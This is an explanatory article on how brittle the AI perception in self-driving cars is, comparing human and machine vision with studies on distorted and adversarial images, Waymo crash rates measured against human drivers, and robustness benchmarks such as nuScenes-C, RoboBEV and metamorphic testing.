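*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known image classifiers at recognising distorted photographs, and people did clearly better. Each photograph showed one of 16 familiar things, such as a dog, a car or a chair, and the researchers distorted it in one of twelve ways. Participants saw each picture for 200 ms, then visual noise that limits further processing, and then clicked on a category. The researchers collected 82,880 answers, from only five or six people in most of the experiments. Such small groups are normal in research on basic vision, but they provide little evidence of how much people differ.

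People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion did far better than people on that distortion, but often did not carry this over to others. After training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network did no better than guessing on a different kind of noise that looks much the same to a person. Training on a wide mix of distortions barely helped. Accuracy on a type of noise left out of the mix was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Geirhos's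 group gave falling confetti as an example of how this could affect a self-driving car. People who have never seen confetti can still recognise what is behind it.

Much larger training sets had closed most of the gap in accuracy by 2021. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models, trained on 14 million to 940 million images instead of the standard one million or so, matched or beat people on most of the sets. People still did better on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures in which an object's shape and surface texture suggest different things. Fine texture helps little with these, so a viewer has to rely mainly on overall shape.

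Those results left open whether the models had become better at coping with unfamiliar pictures or whether noise and blur were no longer unfamiliar, since pictures from the web contain plenty of both. To find out, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online for *LAION-C*, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. They tested 58 models and 19 students, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best model and the best student did about equally well on three of the distortions. The best model was far ahead on the other three, which covered parts of the object or changed its brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

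This comparison somewhat favors the models, because it matches the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people, choosing them separately for each distortion. But the large lead that people had in 2018 has gone, at least on this task. Newer models have since replaced the ones Li's group tested, so people may have fallen further behind.

The task in all three studies differs from driving. The viewer had to say which of 16 known things a picture showed, but a driver who sees something odd in the road doesn't need to name it, only to realise that it is solid and in the way. A network could therefore do better than people on every distortion in these tests and still be worse at stopping for a chain.

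### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two viewers can get the same number of pictures wrong without getting the same pictures wrong. Researchers measure the overlap with a statistic called error consistency:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture when both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each gets 80 out of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, on average, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they share 12 of their 20 mistakes, they agree on 84 pictures, and *κ* is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A *κ* of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 means their mistakes are identical.

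In LAION-C, *κ* between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for much older models, even though the newer models were more accurate.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), sorting the distortions by how hard people found them so that a heavy blur could be compared fairly with a heavy loss of contrast. People's mistakes almost always overlapped more with other people's than with a model's, and no model came near the level of agreement between people. People's accuracy also varied less than the models' from one kind of distortion to another. However, only four people saw each version of a distortion, and most of the models were several years old, so the findings may not hold for the networks in today's cars.

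In the same data, people still did significantly worse on distorted pictures than on clear ones in 58 of the 65 conditions, and no better than chance in 11. In Xu's analysis, people's performance declines gradually, whereas a model may do very well with one distortion and fail badly on another.

A self-driving car can seem both superhuman and incompetent, partly because its network may make fewer errors than a person overall but still make some that no person would. Those are the errors that end up in videos, and they are harder for other people to anticipate. A driver following a car expects it to brake where a person would, and may be too close to stop in time if it brakes for a shadow.

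### Adversarial images shown to people

Networks have a reputation for brittleness partly because they misread altered pictures that look normal to us. People are not entirely immune to these alterations. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures of animals and vegetables to mislead a group of ten networks, for instance into taking a cat for a dog. The alterations were visible but did not make the cat look like a dog to someone with time to study it. The researchers showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 ms each and asked them to choose between the two labels.

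People made more mistakes on these pictures than on clean ones. The added patterns might have just made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also tested the same patterns turned upside down, which damages a picture about as much but hardly affects a network. People made fewer mistakes with the upside-down patterns than with the upright ones. In another test, both of the labels offered were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label that matched the alteration more often than chance would predict.

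Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the alterations much fainter. In each of the three main experiments, nearly 400 people saw two almost identical versions of a picture, such as an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. With the faintest alterations, which changed each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people in one experiment chose the version altered towards "cat" 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

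An effect of two percentage points above chance is real in a sample of this size, and it suggests that human vision responds to some of the same faint patterns as a network. That fits the earlier finding by Ilyas and colleagues that these patterns carry information about what is in a picture. But the effect shows up only because the experiment forces people to choose between two pictures, and drivers don't have to choose which of two stop signs looks more like a speed-limit sign. Most people would say that neither omelette looks like a cat, and people made few mistakes when Veerabadran's group asked them to classify single altered pictures.

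Brief viewing exaggerates the effect in a similar way. If a stop sign is visible from 60 m, a driver approaching at 30 mph has it in view for about 4.5 seconds, roughly 70 times as long as a picture in the 2018 experiment. The driver won't look at the sign the whole time, but usually gets more than one glance. Even without a time limit, people in a version of the 2018 test mislabelled 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs, against 8.9% of the control pictures. Veerabadran's group accept that these stronger alterations may have worked partly by hiding useful details.

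Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out what a machine had mistaken a picture for. Some of the pictures came from an attack that changes only about 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the image, and can make a network label a subway train as a milk can. Veerabadran and colleagues say that people's choices agreed with the machines', but cite an objection by Dujmović and colleagues that the agreement is weak and depends on which pictures the experimenters choose. Guessing a machine's mistake is also different from making it, since a driver can see why a network might read a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign and still stop.

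All these experiments gave people an easier test than the networks. The researchers could inspect a network and calculate which changes would mislead it, but nobody can do that with a brain, so people faced only attacks designed for machines. The four commercial cars in Wang's sign tests had a similar advantage, since the researchers could not see inside their software either. Elsayed's group point out that people may be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody yet knows how to design. But an attacker today can calculate a sticker to fool a network and has no comparable method for a driver, which matters more for road safety.

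### What drivers spot and what they miss

Drivers can detect danger quickly when they are looking for it. Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid holistic perception and evasion of road hazards*, showed people short clips from dashboard cameras, some of which contained a hazard. Younger adults needed to see about 220 ms of video to detect a hazard, and older adults about 400 ms. To choose which way to steer, they needed about 390 ms and 600 ms respectively. People hardly have time to move their eyes to a second place in 220 ms, so they were probably judging the scene as a whole instead of object by object.

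The participants in that study knew that a hazard might appear. Drivers who are not expecting one can look straight at it and fail to notice it, an error crash investigators call "looked but failed to see". Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018), in *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*, asked 56 adults to judge whether photographs of traffic showed a safe or dangerous situation. The last photograph contained an extra vehicle, either a motorcycle or a taxi. About two-thirds of the people shown the motorcycle did not notice it, compared with about a third of those shown the taxi. Networks may do better than people here. *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) reports that people tend to overlook an object far too large for its surroundings, such as a huge toothbrush beside a sink.

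Unusual inputs can cause trouble for drivers as well as for software, because a driver may never notice an unexpected object. But the driver's problem is usually temporary, since someone who has noticed a motorcycle will not normally forget it because a shadow falls across it.

### School buses, floodwater and work zones

Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses so often that they are a poor standard for how self-driving cars should handle them. In a 2019 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, about 131,000 bus drivers in 39 states counted about 95,000 illegal passes in one day, or roughly seven for every ten drivers. When a Waymo car passed a loading bus in Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles also passed it during the same stop.

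The survey did not record how many vehicles should have stopped, so a failure rate has to be estimated. If each bus makes 30 stops a day and an average of one vehicle has to wait at each stop, about 2.4% of vehicles pass illegally. If five have to wait, about 0.5% do. Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and that could well be true at either rate, given that its cars meet thousands of buses a week. But Waymo's software was built to wait and drove on because of a fault, whereas many of the people who pass a bus have seen it and either break the law on purpose or don't know that it applies to them.

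Floodwater is another hazard that drivers often misjudge. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, more than half of the drownings in US floods happen when someone drives into dangerous water. This figure doesn't measure how often drivers make that mistake, because it leaves out everyone who turned round. But many of the drivers who drowned probably saw the water and drove in anyway, as the Waymo car in San Antonio did.

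People also crash into roadworks. In a 2024 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 64% of highway contractors said that at least one vehicle had crashed into their work zones in the past year. A large contractor may have many sites, so the figure doesn't measure the risk for any one driver. It also doesn't separate crashes caused by speeding from those where a driver decided to go between the cones, so it can't be used to compare how often people and Waymo's cars mistake closed lanes for open ones.

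Human drivers can miss a traffic light that has lost power. In California, drivers must treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but even those who know the rule may not notice the signal. It is easy to overlook from a distance, particularly at night, and a driver following other cars through the intersection may never realise it was there.

### Ability and behaviour

An attentive driver has some advantages over the systems described so far. For example, people can treat something as an obstacle without knowing what it is. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, a driver who couldn't tell what was crossing the road would still have seen that it was crossing.

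People are also good at working out what others intend, such as why an officer has told them to stop. Confused drivers often slow down, as Hogan did at his first police traffic break. His story is only one example, though, and drivers who are confident but wrong may not be cautious, as when people drive into floodwater.

Distraction, impairment and deliberate rule-breaking undo these advantages. Uber's operator in Tempe was watching a television show. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit account for about 30% of US road deaths, according to NHTSA. A driver who passes a stopped school bus to save half a minute may understand the scene perfectly. These weaknesses are a large part of why a self-driving car that fails in odd ways could still crash less often than people do.

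The claim that human drivers handle these inputs easily is therefore true or false depending on the scene and the driver. It is probably true of an attentive driver who meets a chain or a utility pole in daylight at walking pace, although none of the studies above counted how often people hit such things. It is false of drivers in general around school buses. For floodwater, it depends on how deep the water looks. The experiments also don't show how long a driver would keep obeying an officer who had disappeared from view.

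### Supervising a car that someone has attacked

When a person supervises a driver-assistance system, human vision is supposed to make up for the system's mistakes. If a stop sign has been altered, the driver has to see it, realise that the car may not respond, and brake in time. Because the sign still looks like a stop sign, the driver can recognise it easily but has little reason to think that the car will miss it.

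*Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) reports an online survey of 100 American car owners. They rated pictures of a stop sign and a road, each shown clean and altered. The altered road had a dirty-looking patch designed to mislead lane detection. Participants could tell the clean pictures from the altered ones, and they trusted the AI less than themselves. On average, though, their ratings still leaned towards the AI coping with the altered scenes, and they were too confident about the patch in particular.

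Each participant then watched an 11-second simulation of one of two attacks. The car either drove past the stop sign or veered into an oncoming truck because of the patch. Participants in both groups said they would want to take over, more strongly if they had seen the collision, but they generally did not suspect an attack. Some attributed the dirty patch to ice or water. A driver can brake without knowing the cause, but one who thinks the road is merely wet may expect the car to handle it.

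Zhang and colleagues asked people for their opinions without having them drive, so the survey cannot show whether anyone would have reacted in time. It is easy to want to take over after watching a crash. As a rough calculation, a car that brakes gently for a stop sign from 30 mph starts to slow about 45 m before it, while a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 28 m to stop. That leaves 17 m, or a little over a second, to notice that the car has not begun to slow down.

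## Can a car be brittle and still crash less often than people?

A brittle car can still crash less often than people do on city streets. Waymo's driverless cars have hit chains, gates and a utility pole, yet they have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The evidence covers only Waymo, because no other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage to calculate a comparable rate.

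### Crash rates per mile

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's own researchers. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% below the human rate. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation, ran from 87% to 99%.

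By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. If that human rate is right, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 85% and 99%.

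The main outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even slight contact to NHTSA, while people often don't report a dented bumper to anyone. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They excluded 78% of the crashes as too minor. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to count, a rate 68% below the human one (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

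These judgements are subjective, but the researchers could check them against the records. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable and 16% of those they set aside. The study is a preprint, and it isn't fully independent of Waymo because it uses the company's mileage figures.

| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
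|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

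### How the human benchmark affects the result

The choice of human benchmark can affect the comparison more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh's group uses 1.27. Part of the gap exists because Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Most of the rest is probably due to location. Teoh's group used the whole urban area around the city, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

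Waymo's method makes a fairer comparison, since crashes are more common on dense city streets. But its San Francisco result would shrink from a 90% reduction to about 47% if it used the other benchmark. Teoh's group also found a smaller advantage in San Francisco (35% fewer reportable crashes) than in Phoenix (76% fewer). Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in San Francisco on both benchmarks, but the size of their advantage is much less certain than the company's narrow confidence intervals suggest.

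Empty cars also lower the injury count. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from several robotaxi companies. Crashes involving driverless cars were less likely to injure someone, and Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

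Automated cars can crash less often on average and still do worse in some situations. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, compared 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars in matched conditions. According to Jang, they found that automated cars were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely as human-driven cars to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

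Those figures are mainly of historical interest, because they combine driverless cars with human-supervised ones and the method cannot produce a crash rate per mile. Waymo's large reduction in crashes at intersections also makes it doubtful that its current cars are worse at turning. The result for dawn and dusk is harder to check, because Waymo lacks suitable data on when people drive and so doesn't adjust its comparison for time of day.

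### An attentive driver in Santa Monica

The average human driver is a fairly low standard. Waymo also compares its system with NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking towards the danger. The model estimates when such a driver would react to a sudden event and what they would do, so engineers can apply it to a real incident. Engineers cannot use it to calculate a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

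Waymo used the model to defend its system after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of a car in a line of oncoming traffic and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

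In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², the car has to react only about a quarter of a second sooner than the person to produce this difference in speed.

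The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed and the braking. It doesn't include an impact speed or a comparison with a human driver, so Waymo is the only source for both figures.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out how the driver approached the scene. The collision happened during morning drop-off in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" there and kept to the speed limits.

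If the attentive driver in Waymo's comparison had been going 10 mph instead of 17, and the girl had appeared at the same distance, that driver would have stopped before reaching her with the same reaction time and braking. Waymo may be right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but a careful person might still have avoided the collision by slowing down earlier. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion, so it is too early to call this a brittle failure.

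### Why brittle failures barely affect the average

Many brittle failures never enter these comparisons. A car that passes a loading school bus or drives into a closed lane without touching anything has not crashed. Teoh's group left out crashes off public roads, because police records usually do too, and the chain in Tempe hung at the entrance to a parking lot. The group also didn't count being struck by a parking gate's arm as a crash. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required some reports only above a minimum level of damage, so more of these low-speed collisions will probably go unrecorded.

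The collisions with odd objects that do count seldom hurt anyone, partly because many happen at low speed. Only one of the 109 crashes in NHTSA's investigation of Waymo caused an injury.

Most of the reduction in injuries comes from ordinary traffic. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over 271.3 million miles, while its cars had 15. This difference accounts for nearly half of the total reduction. A car that never drives drunk or looks at a phone can avoid many of these crashes even if it fails to understand an unusual obstacle such as a chain.

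The average would also barely change if brittle failures became much more or less common. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 at the human rate, which is an 82% reduction. If brittle failures caused 20 of the 183 (a number invented for illustration), eliminating them would raise the reduction to 84%, and tripling them would lower it to 78%.

Injury crashes provide some direct evidence about more serious collisions with objects. Waymo's cars had two injury crashes that involved no other vehicle or road user, a category that includes hitting a pole or a barrier. At the human rate, they would have had 72. Even if the cars have trouble with such objects, they injure people this way much less often than human drivers do.

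Both comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test. Waymo's cars reportedly entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between October 1 and November 9, 2026, but that count can't be converted to a rate because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles the cars drove in that period. The rate would be 11 per million miles if they drove one million miles, and 1.1 if they drove ten million. There also appears to be no matching figure for human drivers.

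### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet may go a long time without one. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the death rate could still be. If an event happens at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3. So after *n* miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

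Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, which puts the upper limit on its fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. That limit is nearly three times the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's record over that distance is therefore weak evidence about deaths.

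The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a well-known version of this calculation in 2016, using the national rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Teoh's human rate gives about 136 million miles, partly because that rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

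Waymo has now driven almost exactly RAND's distance, but that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. After one death, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figures but does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical test. In simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are promising, but Waymo ran the simulations itself and based them on known crashes.

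The formula also assumes a constant rate, although Waymo keeps changing its software. Cruise's bus crash came ten weeks after a new release introduced the fault. A release like that could be dangerous for weeks and hardly change a total built up over years.

The same reasoning applies to the freeway incidents. Waymo said that the 11 entries into closed lanes caused no collisions. With so few entries, the exact version of the rule gives an upper limit of about 24%, so the true collision rate could be almost one in four. Even that calculation assumes the entries were independent, and some were not.

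### One fault in many cars

Three of those entries happened on the same day at the same Route 101 closure. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that, after similar incidents in the spring, Waymo had recalled almost 4,000 cars at once.

Shared software changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose 100 people drive past a confusing closure in one night, and each has an independent 1% chance of entering it. On average, one person will enter, and the chance of ten or more doing so is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that 100 cars share one program, which mishandles 1% of closures. On average, no cars will enter on 99 nights out of 100, and all 100 will enter on the other night.

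Both cases average one entry per night, but 100 cars in a work zone are far more dangerous to the crew than one. In practice the cars would not all behave identically, since each would arrive at a different moment and in different traffic. The example still shows why a fleet can look faultless for months and then fail several times in a few hours.

Shared faults also affect the statistics, because Waymo's confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent. If crashes cluster, the same number of crashes provides less information, and the intervals should be wider. The effect on Waymo's injury figures is probably small, because its cars are spread over several cities and many of the crashes depend on what another driver did. Clustering would matter much more for figures on lane closures.

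### Is total harm the right measure?

Waymo argues that self-driving cars should be judged mainly by how many people they hurt compared with human drivers. By its figures, replacing a million miles of human driving with a million miles driven by its cars prevents about three injury crashes. It also cites a RAND study that found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. By this reasoning, keeping the cars off the road because of a strange but harmless mistake would lead to more injuries than it prevented.

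Critics accept that total harm matters but want other standards as well. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a good average should not excuse negligent driving in particular situations, and that a company should not lower the total by shifting risk onto more vulnerable people. A human driver with a perfect record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. If a company knows its cars keep making the same mistake, it has a chance to prevent it, so the next occurrence is harder to excuse.

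Teoh and colleagues similarly write that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a service safe, although their results favour Waymo. Waymo partly agrees. It describes the crash comparison on its website as a check on its cars' effect once they are in service, and says it uses a separate process to determine whether each new version is safe enough to release.

The available figures give little sign that Waymo has shifted risk onto pedestrians and cyclists in general. Waymo reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected. The evidence is less clear for drivers behind a Waymo car. Teoh's group found that, per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, though the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Jang found that in the more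 serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit someone else, mainly because they rarely run into anyone.

These categories are too broad to rule out a shift in risk toward small groups. Waymo's tables do not separate road workers or children getting off school buses from other pedestrians. A car could be much safer than a human driver for pedestrians overall but more dangerous for a road crew working behind cones.

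More traffic could also reduce the benefit. Robotaxis drive empty between passengers, and some of those passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out its advantage, but that figure is too low. If Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, its cars reduce injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of all their miles, including empty ones, replace miles a person would have driven.

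Total harm is the better measure for deciding whether a city is safer with these cars than without them. It is much less useful for deciding whether a company should fix or restrict one kind of behaviour, because a dangerous fault is worth fixing however good the average is. Regulators can also restrict a service without ending it. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where no published comparison shows that they are safer than people, but let them keep driving on city streets, where almost all the favourable evidence was collected. Potter reports that before the DMV lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, which a lower overall crash rate would not provide.

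## How is brittleness tested?

Testers can create rare situations on purpose to see how a car handles them. Some distort a detector's input data, which takes few resources but tests only one part of the system. Others put a complete simulated car in front of an obstacle it has never encountered, or search simulated traffic for the events most likely to make the car crash.

### Distorted sensor data

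A common perception test takes recordings of ordinary drives, distorts them and measures how well a detector still finds the objects in them. For *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues designed 27 such distortions, or corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include snow, fog, camera noise, missing lidar points and a camera that has shifted out of line with the lidar. The researchers applied all 27 to nuScenes, a public set of recordings from six cameras and a lidar, to create nuScenes-C, and 24 of them to the older KITTI set to create KITTI-C.

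A detector's score runs from 0 to 100. It rises when the detector finds more of the objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. The researchers measure the damage as a share of the score on clean data:

relative corruption error = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

The score of BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, fell from 41.7 on clean nuScenes data to an average of 22.8 on corrupted data, a relative corruption error of 45%. The score of BEVFusion, which uses cameras and lidar, fell from 68.5 to 61.0, an error of 11%. The two averages cover somewhat different corruptions, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

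Results for the same corruption can depend heavily on the detector's training data. Simulated snow cut one lidar detector's score on KITTI-C from 84 to 52, but cut another's score on nuScenes-C only from 59 to 56. Dong and colleagues suspect that detectors trained on nuScenes lose less accuracy because its recordings include bad weather.

A lidar takes a fraction of a second to complete a scan, and the car moves during that time, so software shifts the points to compensate. The researchers added small errors to this correction. Nobody watching the road would notice such errors, but they caused some of the largest drops in detection scores. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, fell from 59 to 11, and TransFusion, which also uses cameras, fell from 66 to 9.

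Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar test called RoboBEV on 33 models that build a view of the surroundings from above. They used a different dataset, also named nuScenes-C, with eight camera corruptions at three severities. Models that did well on clean images generally did well on corrupted ones too, with some large exceptions. A company choosing by clean scores would have picked one version of a model called BEVerse over the older DETR3D, 0.47 against 0.42, but in simulated darkness BEVerse kept only 13% of its score, while DETR3D kept 66%.

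Xie's group also removed camera or lidar data from models trained on both. Without camera images, BEVFusion lost about 9% of its detection score. When the researchers kept only the lidar points in a 90-degree wedge ahead, it lost 89%. That left a score of 0.08, while a version trained on cameras alone scored 0.36. The cameras were still working, but the model had learned to rely on lidar and could make little use of the images alone. Having two kinds of sensor doesn't guarantee a backup unless engineers train and test the model with one of them missing.

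Recent models do much better on these tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a detector that scored 70.5 on clean nuScenes data, 69.0 in simulated snow and 68.0 in fog. Losing part of the lidar's field of view still cut its score to 47.3. However, the researchers had trained the part that processes images on every type of corruption in the benchmark. On KITTI-C, that training raised the score in simulated rain from 57 to 87, almost as high as on clean data. The result shows that a detector can learn to handle known faults. It doesn't show how the detector would cope with a fault that nobody had simulated, and Geirhos's experiments with image noise suggest that such training may not carry over.

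These tests also limit how bad the conditions get. *RESBev* (2026), which reuses the RoboBEV procedure with ten corruptions, sets the severities to avoid "excessive performance drops". This makes models easier to compare, since they would all score near zero in a blizzard. But a car on public roads can drive into blinding glare, so its makers also need to know how bad conditions must get before the detector stops working, and whether the system registers the failure.

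*RoboBEV* (2023), the first paper on that benchmark, acknowledges that eight corruptions cannot cover everything a car may meet. Real problems also come in combinations, such as an unusual object in fog. All of these tests score a detector on familiar kinds of object, ten of them in nuScenes. A chain across a driveway is not among them, so a detector could get a perfect score without having to detect one.

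### Objects outside the list

Other tests measure whether a model can detect objects that it has no category for. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), a model has to mark the pixels in a photograph that belong to unfamiliar objects. In one set of 100 test images, these objects can be anywhere in the scene and include animals and unusual vehicles. A larger set has only obstacles on the road ahead, some of them small and distant.

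One of the benchmark's measures captures the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms pixel by pixel. Testers lower the model's threshold until it marks 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it has marked by mistake. For one of the best early methods, that share was about 15% on the first set but under 1% on the second. Newer methods have reduced the 15% to a few percent. In a two-megapixel image, even 1% comes to 20,000 pixels, which in the wrong place are enough to form a phantom obstacle as large as a car appears from some distance away.

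CODA, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), contains 1,500 real scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Detectors trained on large driving datasets found few of these objects. Their average recall was at most 12.8%, where recall is the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how well the detector's box fits the object. This isn't surprising, since most of these detectors had learned to ignore everything outside their categories.

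Anomaly datasets stay small because rare objects are hard to find. Dong and colleagues point out that the pictures also often come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data. If a detector misses a sofa in the road, the cause may be the sofa or the unfamiliar camera. Both benchmarks also use images from a single camera. A car with lidar might detect the sofa anyway, and a car that detected it might still fail to stop.

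### Changing something that should not matter

All the tests described so far need a person to label the right answer. A metamorphic test avoids this by running the software twice, once on the original input and once on an altered version. The tester chooses an alteration whose effect is predictable. If it should have no effect, any difference between the two outputs is an error, even if nobody knows what the correct output was.

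Zhou and Sun, in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019), used this method on the lidar perception of Baidu's Apollo. They added a few stray points to a scan, all of them outside the area where the car could drive. A person would expect these points to make no difference to the obstacles inside that area, so Apollo should have reported at least as many obstacles there as before. In 1,000 scans, it reported fewer in:

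- 2.7% of cases after the researchers added 10 points
- 12.1% after they added 100
- 33.5% after they added 1,000

A full scan has more than 100,000 points, so 10 stray points are less than 0.01% of it. A few insects or drifting leaves beside the road could produce that many stray points. The obstacles that disappeared included cars and pedestrians.

The test does not show how often Apollo would have hit anything. A tracker would compensate for most losses that last a single scan, and Baidu has since replaced the 2018 software. Comparing two outputs also cannot reveal an error that they share. A detector passes the test if it misses a chain both in the original scan and after the tester adds ten points.

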